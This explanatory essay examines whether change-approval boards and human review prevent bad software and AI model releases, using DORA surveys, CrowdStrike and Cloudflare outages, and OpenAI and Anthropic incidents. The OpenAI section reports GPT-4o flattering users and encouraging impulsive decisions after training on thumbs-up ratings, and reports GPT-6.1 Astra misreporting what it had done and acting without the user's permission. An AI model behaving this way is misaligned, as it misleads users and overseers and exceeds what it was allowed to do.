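The software company Puppet Labs ran the early surveys, and DORA later joined and continued them. They cover DevOps, in which the people who write software work closely with the people who run it. Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report* drew on answers from more than 9,200 people from 110 countries about their organisations. Performance was lower where an outside body had to approve releases, and higher where teams relied on peer review.

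"Performance" in that report combined how often a team deployed, how long a change took to reach users, and how quickly the team recovered from a failure. The researchers had dropped the change failure rate from the combined score because it didn't vary with the other three measures. When they analyzed it separately, outside approval had a negligible effect on the failure rate. Outside approval had no effect on recovery time.

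The later surveys had fewer respondents, with 4,976 in 2015, according to TechBeacon, and 3,200 in 2017, according to Puppet and DORA's *2017 State of DevOps Report* (2017). *Accelerate* (2018), by Nicole Forsgren, Gene Kim and Jez Humble, analyses the data from 2014 to 2017. A passage reproduced in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* reports that outside approval was correlated with longer lead times, less frequent deployment and slower recovery, but not with the change failure rate. It concludes that outside approval was worse than having no approval process at all. The link with slower recovery was not in the 2014 report.

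In the 2019 survey of almost 1,000 people, respondents whose organisations required a board or senior manager to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. Those who clearly understood their approval process were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers. DORA sorted teams into four performance groups, whose typical answers were as follows.

| Group | Deployment | Time from finished code to release | Recovery time | Change failure rate |
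|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite | Several times a day | Under a day | Under an hour | 0–15% |
| High | Daily to weekly | A day to a week | Under a day | 0–15% |
| Medium | Weekly to monthly | A week to a month | Under a day | 0–15% |
| Low | Monthly to six-monthly | One to six months | A week to a month | 46–60% |

Low performers made up 12% of the sample. If half of all respondents worked under formal approval, and they were 2.6 times as likely as the others to be low performers, about 17% of those with formal approval would have been low performers, compared with about 7% of those without it. Most people with formal approval, more than four in five, would still not have been low performers.

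Part of the 2.6 figure comes from how DORA defines performance. A team whose changes wait for a fortnightly meeting can't release them within a day, so the board lowers the team's score even if it stops every bad change. The more relevant result is that DORA again found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower change failure rate.

### Larger and rarer releases

DORA traces the poor results to delay. If each release needs a slow approval, teams release less often and put more into each release. A large release affects more of the system at once and is more likely to fail. DORA reports that its 2019 data supported this hypothesis but doesn't give the size of the effect.

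Simple arithmetic accounts for some of it. If each edit has a 2% chance of being faulty, a team that releases 20 edits separately has a failure rate of 2% per release, while a team that releases them together has a failure rate of 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. Both teams can expect the same number of faulty edits, 0.4.

Bundling itself also does harm. Twenty edits contain 190 pairs that might interfere with one another. When something breaks, engineers have 20 possible causes to check instead of one, so diagnosis takes longer. If they roll the release back, they also remove the good edits, which may include security fixes.

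DORA's current guidance describes a vicious cycle in which a company responds to an outage by adding approvals, which delay releases and make them larger, leading to more outages.

The batch-size effect also complicates the finding that boards don't change the failure rate. Suppose a board makes releases three times as large, which would raise the failure rate from 2% to about 6% if the reviewers caught nothing. If the rate instead stays at 2%, the reviewers must be catching about two thirds of the faulty edits, but a survey that compared only failure rates would show no difference. The extra catch rate could therefore be well above zero even though the surveys found no overall benefit.

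### Did the boards cause the trouble?

A company with fragile systems has more reason to set up a board than one whose releases rarely fail. The vicious cycle that DORA describes starts with failures that lead to approvals. A survey taken after that first step would show a correlation between boards and failures even if the boards had done no harm or had prevented some failures.

Size may also explain part of the link. In 2019, organisations with more than 5,000 employees performed worse than smaller ones. DORA attributes this partly to heavy approval processes, but also to tightly coupled systems. A change to one part of such a system affects many others, so it is risky with or without a board.

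The respondents were also judging their own workplaces. In 2014, 83% of them were practitioners such as engineers and administrators, who have to wait for a board's approval and may dislike waiting. Puppet Labs acknowledged that the sample wasn't truly random, but argued that its size and diversity made it representative. A large sample is still biased if DevOps enthusiasts are more likely to answer DevOps surveys.

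The failure measure was too weak to rule out a modest benefit from boards. In 2014 the change failure rate had no strong correlation with any specific practice, including automated testing. Few engineers would conclude that testing is useless, so the same result is weak evidence against boards. The bands in the 2019 table are about 15 percentage points wide. A board could have halved a firm's failure rate, from 14% to 7%, and left the firm in the same band.

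A firm could test its own board by randomly assigning comparable changes either to the board or to peer review alone. It would need about 3,200 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in harmful releases from 10% to 8% at the usual 5% significance level. A reviewer who catches a fifth of the bad changes, as in the first worked example, would produce that drop.

Removing a board can also cause problems. In the 2017 survey, low performers deployed more often than the year before but reported higher failure rates and slower recovery. Puppet and DORA suspect that pressure to deploy faster led low performers to neglect quality. High performers automated more of their testing and change approvals, so they had other checks in place when they moved quickly.

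### How often boards reject a change

A more direct way to judge a board is to count its rejections. The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, examined how firms manage technology changes, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2021) summarised the results. Boards approved more than 90% of the major changes that the regulator reviewed from 2019. At some firms, the board had not rejected any changes.

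A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that a board is useless. In the added-risk formula, the share of changes that a board rejects is p·c + (1 − p)·f. Suppose a board rejects 10% of the changes it reviews. If 20% of those changes are harmful and the board never rejects a good one, it catches half of the harmful ones. If only 2% are harmful, at least four in five of its rejections are mistakes. The approval rate is informative only alongside a record of what happened to the approved changes.

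A board that has never rejected a change is harder to justify. It may still help if engineers prepare more carefully because they expect questions, or if they withdraw weak requests before the meeting. These benefits don't appear in a count of rejections, but a colleague's review might produce them with less delay.

The regulator also found that major changes were twice as likely to cause an incident as standard ones. Participants in its workshops said this was because major changes are complex and hard to break into smaller parts. If a firm sends only its major changes to a board, those changes will therefore probably cause incidents more often than the rest, even if the board reviews them well.

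Outside reviewers may miss faults because they don't know the code. DORA warns that people far removed from a change might not understand its implications, and that reviewers who must consider every change can't concentrate on the risky ones. Peer reviewers know the code better but also miss faults, as they did with the Claude Code bug in March 2026.

Forrester's research supports the point about concentration. Forrester found that effective change management correlated strongly with services being available more of the time. Yet many of the organisations sent every change to a board regardless of risk, and this practice did not correlate with availability, business results or the change failure rate.

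Forrester objects to citing DORA as proof that change management doesn't work. DORA compared central approval with approval by the team, and a firm that tracks its failed changes already has some change process. Firms that were moving to agile methods also tended to consider their change process essential for coordination. A board can warn one team that another is about to restart a shared database, even if it never finds a fault in anyone's code.

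The link with availability has the same weakness as DORA's results. A manager whose services rarely fail will probably call the firm's change management effective, whatever the reason for the good record. Still, Forrester and DORA have different sympathies, and neither found that heavy approval reduced failures. A firm therefore has little reason to send routine changes to a board. It remains unclear whether a board catches much when it sees only the risky ones.

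### Review when AI writes the code

AI tools let engineers produce changes faster. Lukasz Olejnik, a cybersecurity consultant interviewed in *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026), warned that the extra speed may disrupt the way companies check and deploy code. Suppose a board spends two hours on 40 requests, or three minutes on each. If the number of requests doubles, its members can either spend 90 seconds on each, which lowers the catch rate, or leave half of them for the next meeting, which lengthens the delay.

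Reviewers may also have less time to concentrate. An analysis of 164,000 workers by the software company ActivTrak found that focused, uninterrupted work fell by 9% after people adopted AI tools, while time spent on email and messaging more than doubled (cited in Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*). These figures cover workers in general, not just code reviewers.

Some projects now finish before a traditional board would meet. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that an Amazon team called Velocity Labs took an open-source AI model from concept to public release in less than a week.

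Approving a change is a different task from approving an AI agent's individual actions. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer argues that human oversight of AI breaks down under repetition. That argument is about people who approve one AI recommendation after another. Someone who reviews a release usually makes fewer decisions, can consult test results, and decides for every user at once. Evidence of fatigue among people approving individual actions therefore doesn't show how many bad changes release reviewers catch, although a reviewer with a long queue of similar AI-written changes may tire in much the same way.

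Outages also led to more approvals in Amazon's retail business. Its website had four serious incidents in a week in early March 2026. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, an outage on 2 March reportedly led to 120,000 lost orders, and another on 5 March led to 6.3 million. The *Financial Times* then reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes.

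Amazon denied reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one incident had involved an AI tool and none had involved AI-written code. Roytburg cites a *Financial Times* report that an internal document originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was removed before the meeting to discuss them.

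Several outlets reported on internal documents describing a broader measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Engineers changing those systems had to get additional approvals, write more documentation and pass automated reliability checks. These rules are compatible with Amazon's denial if they applied regardless of how engineers wrote the code. The reports date from the start of the reset, so they don't show whether it reduced outages. Because Amazon introduced the approvals and automated checks together, a later fall in outages would not show which had helped.

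Amazon's diagnosis gives limited support for requiring extra sign-off. In the one incident that involved AI, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have. A senior engineer who consulted the same wiki might have approved the change. Limiting how far a mistake can spread would have reduced the damage even if every reviewer had missed this one.

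## CrowdStrike and Cloudflare: fast updates that caused outages

Removing a slow approval step is dangerous if changes then reach every user at once. The security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare used to send some kinds of update to all their customers at the same time, to keep up with attackers, who change their methods quickly. Three of these updates caused large outages in 2024 and 2025.

This section relies mostly on the companies' own incident reports. Both companies had a motive to present the faults as rare and now fixed, but the reports describe the code and timing in enough detail to judge whether a person reading the change request would have noticed a problem.

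### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches a company's computers for signs of attack. Its sensor, which is installed on each computer, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The sensor loads early in startup so that it is already running when malware tries to launch.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests on new versions of the sensor, then released them to its own staff, then to early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection rules took a shorter route. An automated validator checked them, and CrowdStrike then released them to customers all at once, including those who had stayed behind on the sensor.

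The fault dated from February 2024, when version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a type of rule for spotting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the rule type's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The early rules and the 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the missing value. The rule type passed a stress test in March, and four rules of this type then worked normally on customers' computers.

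On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. The validator compared them with the definition, which listed 21 fields, and passed them. On customers' computers, the sensor tried to read a 21st value past the end of the list. When an ordinary program makes this mistake, usually only that program crashes, but the sensor was running in the kernel, so Windows itself crashed.

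Microsoft estimated at the time that 8.5 million Windows computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected any computer that had been switched off or offline. The rest already had the faulty file on their disks, and many crashed again at each restart before they could download a corrected one. Staff often had to start each computer in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. It took until 29 July for CrowdStrike to report that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online.

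An approver reading the request would have seen two short detection rules that had passed validation and belonged to a type with four successful releases. The mismatch was in sensor code that customers had been running for almost five months. People had already had chances to find it, since CrowdStrike tested the rule type manually as well as automatically, and a person chose the test data that contained the wildcard. An approver might have asked whether anyone had tried the new rules on a real Windows computer, but a company that has thought of that question can automate the test.

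A staged rollout would have prevented most of the damage. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity, so the first group would probably have failed within minutes. If that group had been 0.1% of the total, about 8,500 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. Automatic rollback without stages would have helped much less, because a computer that crashes while starting can't receive the older file. A few hours' delay would barely have reduced customers' protection, because the new rules were meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques.

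CrowdStrike made several changes over the following weeks:

- The tool that builds the sensor now checks that the number of values matches the definition.
- The sensor checks the length of the list before reading from it.
- CrowdStrike tests every new rule before release, instead of relying on the test of the first rule of its type.
- New rules go to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step to measure their effect.
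- Customers can choose when and where to install new rules.

CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code. It did not announce a human sign-off for each update, but customers can now add their own approval step by holding new rules back until other companies have tried them.

### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's network stands between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. About 20% of all websites use it, according to figures cited in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists which traits of a request to consider. Cloudflare regenerated this file every five minutes and sent it to its entire network to keep up with new bots.

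In *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, the company's chief executive, Prince (2025), traces the failure to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query that built the file retrieved the columns of a table without specifying which database to use. The change gave the query access to a second set of columns, which added duplicates to the file. The file normally listed about 60 traits, but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 in the software that handles web requests, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

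Visitors to many websites saw an error page. An older version of the same software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots also blocked people.

Prince describes the outage as Cloudflare's worst since 2019 and the only one since then to stop most of its core traffic, though he doesn't give an exact share. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring service, found that a "significant percentage" of the Cloudflare-dependent services it watched were failing within minutes. In Prince's timeline, the first errors appeared at 11:28, most traffic was back by 14:30 and all services were restored by 17:06. The main disruption therefore lasted about three hours, although *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan Cloudflare published a month later, puts it at about two hours and ten minutes.

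Cloudflare rolled out the permissions change gradually, which made the fault harder to find. Only database servers that already had the new permissions produced a bad file. Every five minutes the network received a new file that could be good or bad, so it kept recovering and failing again. Engineers suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, happened to go down at the same time. The gradual rollout gave little protection because the file still went to every server at once. To limit the harm, Cloudflare would have had to release the file gradually too.

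There were 288 versions of the file a day, too many for a person to approve each one, but a program could have checked its length in a fraction of a second. A person could have reviewed the permissions change, but the request would have described an improvement to database security, and the faulty query belonged to a different system. An engineer who knew both systems might have asked which queries relied on the old permissions, but one who knew only the database would probably have approved the change.

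With a staged rollout, the first few servers to receive the bad file would have failed while the rest kept using the old one. Automatic rollback could also have helped, because an automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors. But restoring the previous file once would not have been enough, because another bad file could arrive five minutes later. Engineers had to stop the system from producing new files before they restored an old one.

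### Cloudflare, 5 December 2025

React is a widely used toolkit for building websites. React2Shell, a flaw in the part of React that runs on servers, let a stranger take control of a server with a single request and no password. It was rated 10 out of 10 for severity. The React team received a report of the flaw on 29 November and released a fix on 3 December (React, 2025). The team had worked with hosting companies on temporary protections, but told users to update immediately and not to depend on those protections.

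Cloudflare (2025) reports in its announcement of the protection that it began blocking the attack on 2 December, the day before the flaw became public. It used a rule in its firewall, which inspects incoming requests for signs of an attack. But the firewall inspected only the first part of a large request. According to Cloudflare's *Increased WAF payload limit for all plans* (2025), the limit was 128 KB for its largest customers and lower for others, while React commonly accepts up to 1 MB. On 5 December, engineers began raising the limit to 1 MB to close this gap.

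Cloudflare released that change gradually, and it did not cause the outage. During the rollout, its engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. They switched the tool off because they didn't need it at the time and customers' traffic didn't depend on it. They made this second change through a global configuration system that reaches every server within seconds (Cloudflare, 2025).

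The engineers followed a written procedure for switching off rules, which had worked several times before. But nobody had used it on a rule that ran another set of rules, as the test tool did. The software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for the results the rule would have produced, found nothing and failed. The bug had been in the code for years.

The outage lasted 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. It affected the customers who were still on the older version of Cloudflare's software and used its standard set of firewall rules. They accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic.

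Switching off an internal tool looks safer than changing the firewall, so a reviewer would almost certainly have approved it. But after the November outage, Cloudflare knew that instant global changes were dangerous and was already reviewing the system that made them. Someone with the authority to refuse any non-urgent change through that system could have blocked this one without knowing about the bug. A standing rule could have done the same without anyone reviewing each request. After this change caused another outage, Cloudflare imposed a stricter rule, halting all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and undo them.

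The timeline makes it possible to estimate how much staging and automatic rollback would have reduced the outage. Automated alarms led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change, and the eventual reversal took about a minute to reach every server. An automatic rollback triggered by those alarms would have ended the outage after about four minutes. The table assumes that the first stage covers 1% of traffic and that alarms respond as fast to a small failure as to a large one. The last column converts each outage into the equivalent number of minutes with all of Cloudflare's web traffic down.

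| Release method | Share of traffic failing | Duration | Equivalent total shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it happened | 28% | 25 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Automatic rollback only | 28% | 4 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Staged rollout, manual reversal | 0.28% | 25 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Staged rollout and automatic rollback | 0.28% | 4 minutes | under 1 second |

Rollback alone would have removed about 84% of the harm, and a small first stage alone 99%.

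### How Cloudflare changed its releases

Before these outages, Cloudflare released software in stages. Each new version went to its own employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and the system could reverse it automatically. Configuration changes did not go through this process. Cloudflare (2026) reports that it has since built a system, Snapstone, that releases them the same way. A server that receives a configuration file it can't read now keeps using the last one that worked. If there isn't one, it lets traffic through without a bot score. Cloudflare expects a repeat of the November fault to affect only a small percentage of traffic.

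Cloudflare also added human review, but only for certain code. AI tools check all new code against written engineering rules, and any code that seems to break a rule needs extra review by a person. Cloudflare argues that these rules would have stopped the code behind both outages, but it wrote some of the rules with those outages in mind, so this is weak evidence of how many future faults they will catch.

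Some existing safeguards made both outages longer. Cloudflare's access controls kept engineers from using tools they needed for the repair, and some internal systems were down because they depended on the failed network. The company has since set up backup access to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using it in April 2026. Delaying access during an outage does the same kind of harm as delaying approval of a fix, but the harm per day, h, is far higher than usual.

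The repair programme caused another outage before it was finished. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff used to remove these by hand on request. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that engineers automated this step to make it safer. Because of a bug, the new task retrieved all customers' address ranges instead of only those awaiting removal, and began deleting them. It removed about 1,100 of 4,306 ranges in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it, and it took more than four more hours to restore them all.

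People had reviewed this code, but the review and initial testing focused on the steps a customer would take and missed what the task would do on its own. The task worked through the list gradually, so three quarters of the ranges were unaffected, but no automatic check measured the damage and stopped the task. Without such a check, a gradual release still depends on someone noticing the problem in time. Cloudflare had removed the manual step before finishing the safeguards that were supposed to replace it.

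### Was the extra protection worth an outage?

Cloudflare's main rule against React2Shell had been running for more than two days by the morning of 5 December. A fair comparison therefore weighs the outage against the extra protection from inspecting larger requests.

That extra protection was probably small for the largest customers. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports 582 million hits on its blocking rules between 3 and 11 December, and 99% of the requests it analysed were no larger than 66.5 KB, well below the old 128 KB limit. Customers on the two cheaper paid plans had more to gain, because their limit was 8 KB and between 1% and 10% of the requests were larger. These percentages could understate the danger, because much of the traffic came from automated scanners, while a determined attacker can pad a request until it exceeds any limit.

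Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) later announced a return to the old limits on all paid plans, because the 1 MB limit had caused a surge in false positives (harmless requests that the firewall flagged as attacks). Paying customers could still ask for the higher limit, and free customers kept it. Cloudflare evidently decided that the additional inspection was not worth the disruption for most paying customers.

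A successful React2Shell attack could do much longer-lasting damage than a 25-minute outage. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes a server that attackers first entered about two hours before the Cloudflare outage. Over the next two days, several groups installed cryptocurrency miners and backdoors that would let them return. The owner found out only when a user reported that someone had defaced the website.

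There were few known victims compared with the number of exposed systems. *Over 600K Sites Exposed to Critical React Server Components Flaw* (Underhill, 2025) cites a scan that found more than 644,000 exposed domains. Microsoft (2025) identified several hundred compromised machines, and the security firm Palo Alto Networks counted more than 60 victim organisations, according to CyberScoop. Each firm sees only part of the internet, so the true totals must be higher.

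An outage at a security company can also weaken its customers' security. After the November failure, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or set up new services "just for now", and whether anyone planned to undo these workarounds. A cost estimate based only on lost sales would leave out these security risks.

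A full comparison needs numbers that are missing from Cloudflare's reports. Cloudflare gives the share of traffic that failed, but not how many businesses this affected or what they lost. It also doesn't say how many customers were running unpatched versions of React behind the firewall, or how many attacks above the old size limits would have succeeded.

To illustrate the comparison with invented figures, suppose the outage cost customers $10 million in total, each break-in costs $100,000, and inspecting larger requests would prevent 100 break-ins in the first week. That week's protection would then be worth $10 million, equal to the cost of the outage.

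But Cloudflare could have kept the protection and avoided most of the outage by switching off the test tool in stages. Suppose this had delayed the larger inspection limit for everyone by an hour. One hour is 1/168 of a week, so the delay would have allowed about 0.6 break-ins, costing roughly $60,000. Since staging would have prevented nearly all of the $10 million loss, it would have been worth the delay if the chance of such an outage was above 0.6%. Estimating the real chance would require knowing how many global configuration changes Cloudflare makes, which its reports also omit. With the same invented figures, a change advisory board that held the change for a week would have allowed break-ins costing $10 million, as much as the outage, and would probably have approved the change anyway.

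## Model and prompt updates at OpenAI and Anthropic: two failures of review

The faults at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare crashed computers or filled screens with error pages, so people noticed them quickly. But when a change makes an AI model's answers worse, every request still gets a reply. Automated checks are worse at catching such faults, which should leave more for human reviewers to find. At OpenAI in April 2025, some testers sensed a problem that the measurements had missed, and the company launched the update anyway. At Anthropic in March 2026, a bug got past every reviewer.

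### What OpenAI checked before launch

OpenAI's April update made GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered people, but it also agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which OpenAI considers a possible risk to mental health. Before launch, the company's process included four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations tested maths, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness.
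- Experienced model designers spent time talking to the model. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check".
- Safety evaluations looked mostly for direct harm by malicious users, and also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide. A bad result here could block a launch.
- An A/B test gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one.

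None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI also had some evaluations for deception and hallucination (confident false statements), which it used more to track progress than to block launches.

The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good test results, and it chose to launch.

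The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a new reward signal in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up ratings, so a model trained to earn them will tend to do well on it, whether or not its answers are good for users. The testers' impressions did not come from these ratings.

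### Should the testers have prevailed?

The software developer Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to overrule the vibe checks on the basis of evaluations and A/B tests. OpenAI also says the launch was the wrong decision. Both judgements were made with hindsight. The testers' complaint was vague, and OpenAI has not published how often testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they object to every change of style, an objection is only weak evidence that an update is bad.

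Still, testers' objections can justify a delay even if they are usually wrong. Suppose that launching a bad update does 100 units of harm and delaying a good one does 10. Delaying is the better choice whenever the chance that the update is bad exceeds 10 / (100 + 10), or about 9%. If the testers' objections are right only one time in five, that chance is 20%, well above the threshold. Delaying a good update does little harm because users already have a working model, and the developers can use the time to find out what bothers the testers.

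The testers' catch rate therefore differs from the gate's. The testers noticed something, but the people with authority to stop the launch gave more weight to the numbers. If those people always do so, even perceptive testers add nothing to the gate's catch rate.

### The reversal, and what a two-day wait would have added

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) quotes the chief executive, Sam Altman, who admitted that day that the model had become "too sycophant-y and annoying" and promised fixes, some of them the same day. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took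 around 24 hours.

A slower rollout would have reached fewer people before the complaints arrived. It might not have revealed the problem any sooner, because the A/B test was already a small first stage and its results had looked good. A small group of users can also easily miss a rare harm.

Willison (2025) published the relevant lines of the system prompt before and after the fix, which replaced an instruction to match the user's tone and "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid ungrounded flattery. An OpenAI employee at first blamed the old prompt for the behaviour, but the company later confirmed that the instruction to match the user's vibe was not the cause. The new wording still reduced the harm while engineers restored the old model. An approver who insisted on a confirmed diagnosis would have delayed a useful fix.

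No such approver delayed the fix, but a hypothetical wait shows how much was at stake. Suppose that OpenAI had required two days of approval for the prompt change. The estimate below rests on several assumptions:

- The prompt fix went live at the end of Sunday and halved the harm. OpenAI says only that it mitigated much of it.
- The rollback ran from noon on Monday to noon on Tuesday and moved users back at an even rate.
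- One full-strength day means a day on which every user has the faulty model without the prompt fix.

| Scenario | Full-strength days of exposure after Sunday |
|---|---|
| As it happened | 0.5 |
| Hypothetical two-day wait for the prompt fix only | 1.0 |
| Hypothetical two-day wait for the prompt fix and the rollback | 2.5 |

If the prompt fix alone had waited for approval, approval would have come late on Tuesday, after the rollback had made the fix unnecessary. If the rollback had waited too, the last users would have got the old model back on Thursday.

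OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. Each of them used it on at least one day, so the average day had at least 71 million users. If they all received the faulty model, the wait for the prompt fix would have added at least 36 million person-days of exposure, and the wait for both changes at least 143 million. For most people, a day of exposure meant some irritating flattery. But some were relying on the model for deeply personal advice, and a day of encouragement to act on impulse could be dangerous for a person in crisis.

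### OpenAI's new rule for launches

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to explicitly approving the model's behaviour for each launch. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test results are good. The company also added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and planned an optional "alpha" phase to let interested users try some models early and give feedback.

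OpenAI has since blocked a launch over a model's behaviour. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due out in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had become worse, in that it was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission.

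The decision had a drawback, since the new model was also reportedly less lazy. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between staying within the scope of a task and persisting when it gets difficult. But h was low, as it is for most new features. It is unclear from Pearl's account whether evaluations or testers' impressions decided the matter. The account therefore shows that OpenAI will cancel a launch over dishonest behaviour, but not that it would do so on a tester's hunch when the evaluations looked good, as they did for GPT-4o.

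These commitments all apply before a launch, and none of them adds an approval step to a rollback or an urgent prompt fix.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model, whose weights had not changed.

| Change | Live from | Reversed or fixed | Days live |
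|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared to have frozen. In the company's tests, the lower setting gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much shorter waits. Anthropic judged this a good trade and told users about the change in the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic responded with start-up notices and a more visible effort setting, but most people stayed on the default. After more complaints, the company reversed the change.

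A reviewer would have had little to catch, because the tests had measured the effect correctly and the mistake was a wrong guess about what users would prefer. The most direct way to check that guess was to offer the new default to some users and get their feedback.

The bug came from an attempt to save users money and time. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation so the model can take account of why it made each edit. Anthropic keeps a recently used conversation in a cache, a temporary store that makes the next request cheaper to process, but drops it after the conversation has been inactive for a while. Resuming a long conversation after that can be expensive. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), a team member describes an extreme case in which a single message after an hour's break could use up a significant part of a customer's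 allowance.

Engineers therefore decided to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session that had been idle for more than an hour. But the code deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, so it repeated itself and made odd choices. Each deletion also made the cache useless, which probably used up customers' allowances faster.

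Anthropic added the word limits to make a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, less wordy. Under a new line in the system prompt, the model was to write no more than 25 words between tool uses and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested the line for several weeks and saw no decline in the evaluations it ran. After the complaints, staff ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.7 and the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic removed the line in its next release.

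The three faults also made one another harder to detect. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating in early March but could not reproduce the problems at first. Outside the company, Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 records of Claude Code sessions and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms closely matched the causes Anthropic identified, although the company's account doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's findings. A provider could automatically check for the same shift during a staged rollout and raise an alarm if it appeared.

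### How the bug got past everyone

The faulty code passed several human and automated reviews, two kinds of software test, an automated verification step and use by Anthropic's own staff. All six layers of checking missed the fault for related reasons.

The fault appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a quick test of the new feature would not have revealed it. The first deletion after the idle hour was intended, so a tester would also have had to continue the conversation and notice that Claude was still forgetting things. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to find. One affected only Anthropic's internal servers, and the other, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most sessions that staff ran from the command line. Staff also often used a different build from the one customers had.

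The bug was hard to find by reading the code because it arose from an interaction between the program's handling of the conversation, the interface through which it sends requests, and the model's extended reasoning. A reviewer who saw only the proposed change could not see all three. Anthropic later gave its automated review tool the same change, along with the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. A test on one known bug is weak evidence of how often the tool would catch new ones. But it suggests that the reviewers lacked information as well as attention, and that waiting longer for approval would not have given them that information.

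A targeted automated test might have done better. It could have moved the program's clock forward by an hour, sent three messages and checked that the reasoning from the first was still there when the model answered the third. Like the CrowdStrike fault, this one depended on a condition that nobody had thought to test but that was simple to describe once someone had found it.

### New controls on prompt changes

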